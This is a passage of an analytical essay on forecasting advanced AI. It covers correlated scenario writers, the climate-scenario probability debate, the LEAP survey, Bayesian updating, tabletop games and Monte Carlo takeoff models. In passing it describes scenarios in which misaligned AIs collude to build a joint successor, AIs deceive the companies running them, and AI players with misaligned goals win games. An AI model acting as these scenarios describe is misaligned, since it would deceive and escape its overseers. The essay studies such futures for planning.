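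The stories also share plot points. In both AI 2027 and *Arms race*, China steals an American company's model in early 2027. In both AI 2027's race ending and *Loss of control*, misaligned AIs with different goals settle their differences by building a joint successor. These may be good predictions that two teams reached separately. But because the teams had so much contact, the second story doesn't fully confirm the first.

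A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose *n* writers each estimate when AI will automate AI research, and all are equally accurate. Let *r* be the correlation between any two writers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of their estimates is then as informative as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

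Ten writers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent writers. That number stays below 2 no matter how many writers from the same circle join. An eleventh adds less than 0.02, while an equally accurate writer whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds 1. The 0.5 is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real correlation among AI scenario writers.

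Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote AI 2027, ran into the same problem with bets. Most of the bets people offered them depended on whether an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI, would happen in 2027–2028. Someone who took 20 such bets would mostly win or lose them together.

Contact between writers helps them catch mistakes, and writers who study the same evidence ought to agree on some things. Disagreement within a close group can be especially informative, because a difference in background is less likely to explain it. But an organisation that wants to cover more futures would probably gain more from someone who rejects the group's main premises than from another of its members. The Foresight Institute's pathways come closer to offering this outside view because their authors chose neglected futures, but they add little coverage if those futures are very unlikely.

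### What axes show and hide

Axes are most useful when two stories differ on only one of them. The OECD's variants come close to this. *Simple AI Agents* is a variant of *Progress Stalls* with a single score raised from 2 to 3, the one for AI's ability to monitor its own thinking. In the variant, AI can reliably do simple computer tasks without help, and the reader can trace this to the higher score.

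The British stories are harder to compare. *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* have the same capability score, yet *Open Frontier* is much more disruptive. This is useful for officials who think slow progress would mean little disruption. But the stories also differ in who has access to advanced AI, how secure it is and how widely people use it. The published scores at least make these differences obvious.

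A map with two axes can also leave out an uncertainty that matters more than either of them. The Centre for Future Generations didn't use alignment as an axis, so *Take-off* has a single position on its map despite having two endings. In one ending people flourish, and in the other only 220 million are left by 2196, living in enclaves they can't leave. An alignment axis would have separated these endings, but the Centre would have had to drop one of the two axes it chose.

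A map of evenly sized stories also makes them look equally likely. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving odds but decided against it, because it wanted readers to think about each possibility and the decisions leading to it. Yet three of its five stories involve fast progress, so a reader who counts them might give fast progress a 60% chance. *Diplomacy* and *Arms race* follow the same path in automating AI research until 2027, and the team could reasonably have made them one story with four endings. The same count would then give 50%, without any change in anyone's views about AI.

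## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations' stories did not include probabilities, and neither did most of Shell's scenario sets, while AI 2040 gave them for most of its branches. Climate researchers have argued since 2000 about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, and they have seen how readers treat scenarios without them.

### The climate dispute

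In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century. Its experts used six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about population, technology and economic growth. They wrote that no scenario was the most likely, and they gave no probabilities, arguing in part that nobody can quantify what a model omits through lack of knowledge.

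Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that people had to know how likely severe warming was before they could decide what to do about it. If experts gave no odds, readers would supply their own. The IPCC (2007) later summarised this view as saying that decision-makers will inevitably assign probabilities, but without the techniques that experts use to control bias. Within months of Schneider's paper, two climate modellers had to do something similar to estimate the probability of different amounts of warming. They treated 35 of the emissions scenarios as equally likely.

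Two of the experts behind the scenarios, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied that July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. A scientist can repeat an experiment and count how often each result occurs, but the twenty-first century will happen only once, and its emissions depend on what people choose to do. Grübler and Nakicenovic concluded that frequencies for such choices would have no real meaning.

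This argument works against probabilities meant as frequencies, but it is weaker against probabilities that express how confident someone is. A forecaster who gives 20% to each of several hundred unrelated events should see about a fifth of them happen, even though each can happen only once. That check is hard to apply to emissions in 2100, because nobody can score the forecast for decades. Publishing the odds could also change the choices they describe.

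Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) later made a more practical case against consensus probabilities in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They wrote about "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how likely its inputs are or how to value the results. They warned that decision-makers would believe whichever expert probabilities suited their own values. They suggested starting with the available policies, looking for one that does acceptably well in many futures, and only then asking how likely its worst cases would have to be before another policy became better.

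Suppose the electricity company from the Shell example is choosing between the large gas station and the wind farm, and considers the three stories other than *Boom* equally likely. The large station then has the higher average profit only if *Boom* has more than about a 45% chance. A manager who gives *Boom* 10% and one who gives it 40% can both choose the wind farm without settling their disagreement. This approach still uses probabilities, but people only need to agree on whether the chance of *Boom* is above or below about 45%.

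Other critics objected to the detailed storylines as well as to the missing odds. Energy forecasters had long given ranges that were too narrow, and the critics argued that storylines were more likely to narrow people's view of what could happen than to widen it, as scenarios were supposed to do. Added detail makes a story seem more probable and makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. A planner who has read a vivid account of how coal use could soar may overlook duller ways for emissions to reach the same level. If this is right, putting a probability on each story won't be enough, because the person choosing the numbers has read the stories too.

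### RCP8.5 and business as usual

In 2011, researchers published the next set of climate scenarios, also without probabilities. They named each of the four greenhouse gas pathways after the extra heating it would cause by 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, assumes no climate policy and reaches 8.5 watts per square metre, with nearly 5°C of warming by that year.

Many later studies and news reports presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing new. Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected to this label in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They wrote that RCP8.5's designers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that it required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. They estimated that existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming. They asked researchers to call RCP8.5 an unlikely worst case and to study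 more plausible pathways alongside it.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, finding that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5 and arguing that it was still the best match for planning up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on high estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below the pathway. Other researchers value RCP8.5 because it can serve as a stress test, such as for a sea wall that has to last a century, or because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model. These are good reasons to use an extreme scenario, but they don't show that it is the expected outcome.

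ScenarioMIP, the international group that designs scenarios for the next generation of climate models, has since dropped emissions that high. It judged them implausible because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies, and recent emissions had grown more slowly than the old scenario assumed. The group did not assign numerical probabilities to the scenarios it kept, but calling a future implausible is a judgement about probability, so it has moved partway towards Schneider's position.

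Schneider was right about how readers would behave, but the case doesn't show that experts would have chosen good odds in 2011. Renewable energy cost much more then, and China's coal use had been growing rapidly for a decade, so experts might reasonably have given RCP8.5 a higher probability than it deserves today. Odds can go out of date, as stories do, so anyone who publishes them should also say when they made the estimate and what would change it.

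### Asking experts about slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to attach numbers to a set of AI scenarios. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists every month. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The panel's three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

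| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or even days |
| Freelance programming | Does half of the jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all jobs that take five days | Surpasses all freelance programmers |
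| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

An ability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional. It doesn't matter whether anyone uses it, so a robot that regulators have banned would still count.

In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, the average expert's figures were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute put similar scenarios to different people between October 2025 and February 2026. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, report the averages:

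| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| 38 superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| 401 members of the public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The researchers also surveyed 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and this group too thought rapid progress was the least likely. Opinions varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI specialists gave slow progress a probability of less than about 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, so the averages may not represent their professions well.

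All these figures now look too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For example, in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

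LEAP has since used the scenarios mainly to ask what would follow from each. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers benefits in the same way. The median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 85 years by 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

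Answers like these can't be combined into an overall risk until each scenario has a probability. If slow progress has a probability of 28% and rapid progress 23%, and the risk under moderate progress is somewhere between the risks under the other two, the overall chance of catastrophe is between about 4% and 8%. Raising the probability of rapid progress to 50%, and lowering that of moderate progress by the same amount, changes the range to between 6% and 8%.

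Assigning probabilities to scenarios still leaves out much of the uncertainty. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they disagreed about the effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist forecast annual growth of 3.5% for the late 2040s, with typical low and high estimates of 1% and 7%. Two economists could therefore give the three scenarios the same probabilities and still expect very different futures.

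### A share of votes is not a probability

LEAP's 23% for rapid progress came from a survey that asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The survey didn't ask how likely rapid progress was, but the institute first reported the answers as probabilities.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two numbers differ. Consider an expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The expert thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened, and that 15% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The average share of votes to expect is then:

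(0.20 × 90%) + (0.80 × 15%) = 30%

So 30% is the right answer to the survey's question, though the expert believes rapid progress has only a 20% chance. Someone who thinks the panel will vote almost at random whatever happens could give the same answer. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspected that many others had too.

The institute corrected its report. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new wording, in which the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid progress scenario. The institute also defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but that it can count votes and reward whoever predicted them best. This helps because forecasters try harder and reveal more about their skill when they expect to be scored. But a prediction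 of votes is less useful to a reader who wants to know what experts believe about AI. As titotal suggested, the panel could have answered both questions.

### What the probability belongs to

Asking for the best match solves a problem with assigning a probability to any story. LEAP's slow scenario includes a robot that makes coffee, an AI that plans a week's holiday and a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label. Like any story this detailed, it has almost no chance of coming true exactly. It can have a useful probability only if it stands for a class of futures, and that probability depends heavily on which futures the class includes.

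The invented forecast used earlier shows how much the definition matters. It gave an AI milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 13% in 2029 and 12% in 2030. Each year from 2031 to 2035 had 4%, and "later or never" had 20%. Here is the probability of a story set in 2030 under four definitions:

| Futures that count as the 2030 story | Probability |
|---|---|
| The milestone arrives in 2030 | 12% |
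| It arrives between 2029 and 2031 | 29% |
| 2030 is a better match than stories set in 2027 and 2035 | 33% |
| 2030 is a better match than a story set in 2027 | 65% |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row. Removing the 2035 story from the set nearly doubles the weight of the 2030 story, because all the later futures must then count towards the remaining stories. Under the last definition, even a future in which the milestone never arrives counts towards the 2030 story.

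LEAP's question works in this way. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard complained that panellists had no option below "slow" progress, which already assumed a lot of progress. Labelling such a demanding scenario "slow" might also make panellists expect more. One of the report's authors replied that anything slower would count as slow, since panellists were choosing the best match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Progress since then has made Bouchard's estimate that AI had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching even the slow scenario by 2030 look far too low. The objection to the answer options still holds, and applies equally at the top of the scale. "Rapid" covers a future in which AI only just surpasses most professionals, and also one like AI 2027, where superintelligence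 has existed for years. So readers can infer very little from the 23% about how likely AI 2027 is.

Forecasters can avoid most of this by assigning probabilities to clearly defined classes of outcomes and using scenarios as examples of those classes. An observer should be able to tell which class the real future fell into, no future should belong to two classes, and "none of these" should be an option. AI 2040 comes fairly close, because it assigns probabilities to broad government plans and leaves some probability for other plans.

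### Changing the weights as evidence arrives

Bayes' rule says how much the odds should change after an observation. Multiply each scenario's old probability by the chance of seeing that observation if the scenario is true, then divide by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 100%:

P(scenario | evidence) = P(evidence | scenario) × P(scenario) / P(evidence)

Suppose a forecaster initially gives slow progress a 50% chance, moderate progress 30% and rapid progress 20%. The forecaster's signpost is whether, within two years, a company will sell a robot that washes dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen as fast as a person does. The forecaster thinks this has a 10% chance of happening under slow progress, 30% under moderate progress and 80% under rapid progress.

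| Scenario | Old probability | Chance of the robot | Old probability × chance | New probability if the robot goes on sale | New probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50% | 10% | 5% | 17% | 64% |
| Moderate | 30% | 30% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| Rapid | 20% | 80% | 16% | 53% | 6% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **30%** | **100%** | **100%** |

If the robot goes on sale, rapid progress becomes the most likely scenario. If it doesn't, the probability of rapid progress falls from 20% to 6%. Moderate progress stays at 30% either way, because the robot is as likely to go on sale in that scenario as it is overall. People easily miss the second kind of evidence, because a product's failure to appear doesn't make headlines.

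An event that is equally likely in all three scenarios doesn't change their probabilities, however dramatic it is. If companies would build enormous data centres in any of them, the opening of another one is no reason to revise the odds. Forecasters can also make the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. A second newspaper article about the same robot adds almost no new evidence, but a forecaster who treated it as independent evidence of equal strength would raise the probability of rapid progress from 53% to 80%.

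Bayes' rule also can't add a scenario that nobody wrote. It only moves probability among the listed options, so their probabilities will add up to 100% even if every scenario is wrong. If events that were unlikely in every scenario keep happening, the set probably needs another scenario. A "none of these" option helps because it can gain probability when the named scenarios all predict badly.

### Evidence about a shared trunk

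AI 2027's two endings follow the same story up to the committee's vote, so an observation that matches that story supports both endings equally.

Take the earlier invented case of a trunk with a 10% probability that then splits 70/30. An event occurs that was certain in the trunk and had a 50% chance in all other futures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First ending | 7% | 12.7% |
| Second ending | 3% | 5.5% |
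| All other futures | 90% | 81.8% |

Both endings have become more likely, but the first is still 7/3 times as likely as the second. More successes of the same kind would eventually make the trunk almost certain and leave the split at 70/30. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the success of AI 2027's early predictions that its race ending is the more probable one, because both endings share those predictions.

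Other evidence can change the probabilities of the endings before events reach the point where the story branches. If a real company finds that its AI has been deceiving it, its executives' response is evidence of how OpenBrain's committee might vote. Research on detecting deception might also show whether slowing down for a few months would be enough. Neither kind of evidence shows whether AI is following the story's schedule.

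The AI 2027 team's grades for its 2025 predictions cover only the part of the story before it branches. The team got its headline figure, 65% of the story's pace, by averaging over categories of prediction, and related methods gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the team considered this a worse measure. Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. By July 2026, AI Futures Project had new data that suggested progress on the measurable predictions was at about 75% of the story's pace.

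In one of its misses, the team overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because it published the story before METR released an experiment that found AI tools slowed programmers down. AI Futures Project wrote in reply to a reader that by late 2025 the speed-up had reached about the level the team had expected for the start of the year.

These grades are useful evidence about timing. The story takes about 30 months from its publication in April 2025 to the committee's vote. At 65% of that pace, the vote would come in early 2029, and at 75%, in August 2028. The team calculated that takeoff would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029 at the 65% pace. It also expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay progress, before counting any help from AI with the research. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cited the 65% figure as one reason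 to expect automated programming in 2028.

Using a grade to update the scenario's probability requires knowing how well rival forecasts did. Todd found that most had expected too little progress, the opposite of AI 2027's error, and that only the leaders of AI companies had tended to be slightly too optimistic. The grades therefore favour AI 2027's trunk over most published alternatives, although a score of 65–75% would be poor if other forecasts had been nearly exact. The grades don't show whether OpenBrain's committee would slow down, or whether alignment would work if it did.

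### Milestones on a forecasting site

The team graded its own predictions after the fact, whereas the Foresight Institute asked other people to forecast events from its two AI Pathways, *Tool AI* and *d/acc*, in advance. It worked with Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter probabilities for future events, to publish questions about important milestones in both stories. It also offered $5,000, split among eight people, for the best comments.

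Questions like these give a story public milestones, with a current estimate and eventually a definite answer for each one, but they don't give the probability of the whole story. Each milestone could also happen in many futures that look nothing like *Tool AI*, and the story needs several of them to happen together. A milestone can have a 60% forecast even if the whole pathway has a 1% chance.

How much reaching a milestone changes the story's odds depends on how likely the milestone was in other futures. Suppose a reader gives futures like *Tool AI* a 5% chance, and a milestone has an 80% chance in those futures and 60% in all others. Reaching it would raise the 5% to only about 6.6%. If the milestone had just a 10% chance in the other futures, reaching it would raise the 5% to about 30%. Asking forecasters for the milestone's chance in both kinds of future would let readers make this calculation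 and show the writers which of their milestones are worth watching.

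## Many paths from games and computer models

A team that writes a few stories has to judge the odds of each one separately. A team can instead create an ensemble by running a game or computer model many times with varied inputs, then count how often each outcome occurs.

Weather forecasters can't measure the atmosphere perfectly, so every day they run the same model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 15 of 50 runs, their first estimate is a 30% chance of rain. They can then check such estimates against the weather on many similar days and correct their method. AI forecasters can generate paths in much the same way, but they have no past AI takeoffs to check the counts against.

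### Thirty games from one starting point

The AI Futures Project says it has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times. In each four-hour game, 8 to 14 people play roles such as governments, AI companies and the AIs themselves. The game starts in April 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, when an American company has a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The organisation doubts that any AI company will soon be secure enough to prevent such a theft. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

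Most games end with superintelligence and all include cyberattacks, but they otherwise vary widely. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. In some, governments pay so little attention that the leading company ends up with the power. In others, someone invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a third world war. The game starts before the point where AI 2027's story branches, so players can depart from it earlier than readers can.

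Changing one government's attitude can reverse the result of a game. In one variant, the American government is competent and very worried about AI, much as in Plan A, the verified slowdown in AI 2040. Someone who played this variant reported that the humans won easily by agreeing on a pause. In another game the same person played, China had the worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power than the United States and little to offer a rival that was already winning, which may explain the result. But these were single games, so nobody knows how often the result would recur, and a bolder Chinese team might have done better.

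Players can also discover consequences that a writer might miss. In the second game, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's chip factories even more important, because each month's output was now larger relative to the computing power that remained.

Intelligence Rising is an older game that starts at an earlier stage of the race. Teams play states, such as the United States and China, and developers, such as Microsoft and Baidu. Its published lessons draw on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. The facilitators saw races between developers destabilise the world and players reach international agreements that proved fragile. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These patterns recurred across games, but the facilitators don't offer them as estimates of how often such things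 would happen in reality.

RAND uses games to study a single decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, and RAND has also reported on four runs of another, Robot Insurgency. Players act as the president's senior national security officials, discuss a crisis and recommend a response. Every group faces the same crisis, so differences in their advice must come from the players and their discussion. The games help show how officials might react, but they can't show whether the advice would work.

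### Why the share of games is not a probability

The AI Futures Project describes its endings with words such as "sometimes" and "in a few cases". Exact counts would be of limited help. Suppose 3 of 30 games ended in world war. If the games were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of games ending in war would be about 2% to 27%. Playing more games would narrow that interval, but would only improve the estimate of how often this particular game ends in war.

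Every game takes AI 2027's story up to April 2027 as given, but the real world might never reach that starting point. The organisers also choose some of the inputs. In at least some games, the person playing the AI draws its goals from a range that includes both aligned and misaligned ones, so the share of games with a misaligned AI partly reflects the range the organisers chose.

Players also bring their own expectations. Someone who has read AI 2027 may expect the AI to deceive people and look for signs of deception sooner than a real official would. A player who starts a war loses nothing when the game ends, and may find four hours of careful diplomacy dull. Facilitators have to decide whether a cyberattack succeeds or a treaty holds, so if the same few people run most of the games, their opinions affect most of the results.

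If shared rules and facilitators gave the results of any two of Intelligence Rising's 43 games a correlation of 0.2, the earlier formula for writers who share errors would make the 43 games worth only about 4.6 independent ones. The 0.2 is invented, but even a modest correlation greatly reduces how much more can be learned by repeating the game.

Games are better evidence of what could happen than of how often it would happen. If a treaty collapses in a game because neither side can inspect the other's data centres, the players have found a weakness that negotiators can work on, even if the collapse happened in only one game.

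### How the AI Futures Model generates paths

Computer models can produce far more paths than games. The AI Futures Project released a model in December 2025 to forecast when AI will automate coding and how fast takeoff will be. The organisation later described a much simpler version with three inputs that illustrates how an ensemble works.

The first input is how much AI speeds up programmers today. The second is how long the gain beyond normal speed takes to double, so that a speed-up of 2 times becomes 3, then 5, then 9. The third is the speed-up at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, a milestone called the Automated Coder. The time until that milestone is:

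months = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up today − 1)]

The first row below uses Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates from August 2026, as the AI Futures Project reports them. The other rows are invented draws from the range of values a forecaster might consider possible.

| Run | Speed-up today | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
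| 1 | 2× | 5 months | 20× | 21 |
| 2 | 1.5× | 8 months | 20× | 42 |
| 3 | 4× | 3.5 months | 20× | 9 |
| 4 | 2× | 8 months | 32× | 40 |
| 5 | 1.5× | 5 months | 32× | 30 |

Two of the five runs reach the milestone within two years, so the estimated chance of it arriving by then is 40%. A real ensemble would have many more runs and draw likely values more often than unlikely ones. Forecasters call this method Monte Carlo simulation.

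The first run also uses the median of every input column, but it finishes in 21 months, compared with a median finishing time of 30 months. A story that uses the author's best guess for every input can therefore finish noticeably earlier or later than the ensemble's median.

The full model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. In the first, AI improves until it can do all of a company's coding. In the second, it develops "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself as far as it can. Each run draws values for the inputs, such as how quickly research taste improves, and follows their effects through all three stages. Some inputs come from data, and the rest are the authors' guesses.

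In some runs, AI goes from matching the best researcher to being superintelligent within months. In others, self-improvement slows, and AI becomes superintelligent only after companies acquire more computing power.

### Where AI 2027 falls among the runs

One way to compare a run with AI 2027 is to divide the time each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes by the time the previous doubling took. If this ratio is below 1, the doublings get faster. In the takeoff model published with AI 2027, the ratio was about 0.7. In the newer model's median case it is 1.2, counting only improvements in research taste. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months with a ratio of 0.7 and 45 months with a ratio of 1.2.

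With Eli Lifland's estimates as inputs, 38% of the runs had doublings that got faster, and 17% had a ratio of 0.7 or less. The chance that the whole takeoff would be as fast as the older model's median was also 38%, which is higher than 17% because computing power and coding improve as well.

Speed and timing were related. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a ratio below 0.7, twice the share in the whole ensemble. If, for example, 10% of all runs reached that milestone in 2027, then 3.5% of all runs would combine AI 2027's date with its fast doublings. Treating the two as independent would give only 1.7%.

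An ensemble makes combinations like this easy to find, but this one comes partly from the authors' choice to correlate the inputs for coding and research taste. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that earlier dates go with faster takeoffs. He thought a later takeoff might be extremely fast because companies would have built up so much computing power by then.

These shares date from December 2025. Over the next three months, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his forecast by a similar amount. Early runs would therefore be more common with the newer inputs.

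The AI Futures Project also compares a scenario with a distribution on its home page. The chart shows when each team member expects AI to automate software engineering, and a bracket marks the dates in AI 2040's five plans. Viewers can see how much probability falls outside those dates, though they can misread charts like this too.

### Mistakes that every run shares

The range of results in an ensemble reflects only the inputs the forecasters chose to vary, so it can understate how much they don't know. Every run uses the same equations, so any error in them affects all the results.

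This happened with the timelines model that accompanied AI 2027. With its central inputs, that model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project traced this delay of almost five years to several changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI with research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
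| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |
| Other revised estimates, mainly of how fast AI's coding ability grows | 1 year |

Part of the first change came from correcting an assumption the team hadn't noticed. The older model treated further software progress as no harder than earlier progress. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. Running that model a million times would have given a very precise distribution without exposing either mistake. The team wrote that improving the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

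Bad inputs can matter just as much. Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built an earlier model of takeoff. The research group Epoch AI coded it and ran the simulations, as it explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. *Monte Carlo analysis*, one of the accompanying reports, drew inputs according to Davidson's beliefs and gave an 89% chance of full economic automation before 2100 and a 74% chance of a slow takeoff. The AI Futures Project says that Davidson's settings implied AGI around 2040, but that updating them for faster growth in computing power and better algorithms moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. That is a shift of about a decade from new inputs, with the same equations.

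Forecasters have to use judgement to adjust for what a model leaves out. In December 2025 Lifland set his own median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He also raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, because the model left out AI's effect on making computer hardware and on the wider economy.

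In August 2026, Brendan Halstead limited how long takeoff could last in most of the individual runs and set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them. He also thought the model was overconfident in giving a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030, and lowered it to 60%. To make the set of runs match the new figure, he changed how much each run counted but not its path. In a simple version, every run that reaches the milestone by January 2030 counts as 60/70, or 0.86 of a run, and every other run counts as 40/30, or 1.33.

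By then the model could estimate how capable the Automated Coder must be from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up for programmers, or the revenue of AI companies. All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the methods share the rest of the model, and the same people set the inputs for all three. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admitted that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

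Epoch AI also has a model of the economic effects of automation, called GATE. Epoch AI recommends using it to study general patterns and warns that its numerical predictions are much less reliable. This is good advice for most ensembles about advanced AI. If takeoff is faster in nearly every run where research taste improves quickly, that pattern is probably more reliable than the exact share of runs that end before 2030.

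Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so none of the runs includes a government slowing it down. For readers of AI 2027, this is the biggest gap. The ensemble covers a far wider range of takeoff speeds than AI 2027's two endings, but it leaves out the decision that separates them. In the tabletop games, by contrast, players make many different political decisions from a shared technological starting point.

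### Finding the conditions in which a policy fails

Planners can't read thousands of runs, so scenario discovery summarises them by looking for a short description of the futures in which a policy fails. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, explained that decision-makers could then hedge against those futures and make their policies more robust. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert published a fuller account of the method in 2010.

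The planners first choose a policy and define failure. For example, they might propose a programme of alignment research that needs 12 months between the Automated Coder and superintelligence, and count any shorter gap as a failure. Next they list the uncertain inputs, choose a range for each, and run the model with many combinations of values. They then mark every run in which the policy fails.

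A computer then searches for simple conditions that most of the failures share, such as "research taste improves quickly and companies have plenty of computing power". One common algorithm starts with a box that contains every run. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the cut that leaves the highest share of failures inside. Each side of the final box is a limit on one input. The planners look at boxes of several sizes, pick one they can explain, and use it as their scenario.

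Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, lists three things that make a box useful. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Interpretability depends on how many inputs the box restricts, since people find two conditions easier to understand than six.

Suppose the research programme fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and the planners are considering two boxes:

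| Conditions | Runs in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste improves quickly | 380 | 180 | 180/200 = 90% | 180/380 = 47% |
| Research taste improves quickly and computing power is plentiful | 150 | 120 | 120/200 = 60% | 120/150 = 80% |

The first box contains almost all the failures, but the programme succeeds in more than half the futures in it. The second gives a much more reliable warning but misses 80 failures. An official looking for a signpost that justifies an expensive emergency plan might choose the second, while someone checking for overlooked dangers might prefer the first.

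*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the EMA Workbench software, gives a more extreme example, using a setting from Bryant and Lempert's work. Of 882 runs, 89 are cases of interest. The algorithm finds a box of 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so the density is 100%. But the coverage is only 51%, and the box restricts six inputs. A planner who wrote a story about that box alone would leave out the other 44 cases.

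Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method in two experiments and interviewed decision-makers for *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (2015). Participants preferred more accurate scenarios, so a planner might accept an extra condition or two if they make a box noticeably more accurate.

Elsewhere in the study of scenarios, coverage means a share of total probability, but here it has a different meaning. Planners often spread their runs evenly across the possible inputs because they can't agree on what is likely. If a policy fails in 20% of such runs, that doesn't mean it has a 20% chance of failing, because the failures might all require computing power to grow faster than anyone expects. Someone has to judge how likely the conditions in the box are, but that is a much narrower question than how likely every possible future is.

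The examples in *scenario discovery*, an online guide, come mostly from climate policy and water management. The same approach would suit models of AI, and the AI Futures Project's comparison of early runs comes close to it. If the outcome of interest is reaching a superhuman coder in 2027, a doubling ratio below 0.7 defines a simple box. The box contains 35% of the early runs (its coverage), and the share of runs inside it that are early (its density) is about twice the share among all runs. Fast doublings therefore make an early date more likely, but they would be a poor summary of the early runs, since 65% of them lie outside the box.

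The model could also help test policies more directly. In August 2026 the team started simulating how the leading company trains its best AI model, partly to predict what would happen if governments limited the computing power available for AI development. Researchers could simulate such a limit with thousands of different inputs and look for the conditions in which it gains too little time.

### Turning runs back into stories

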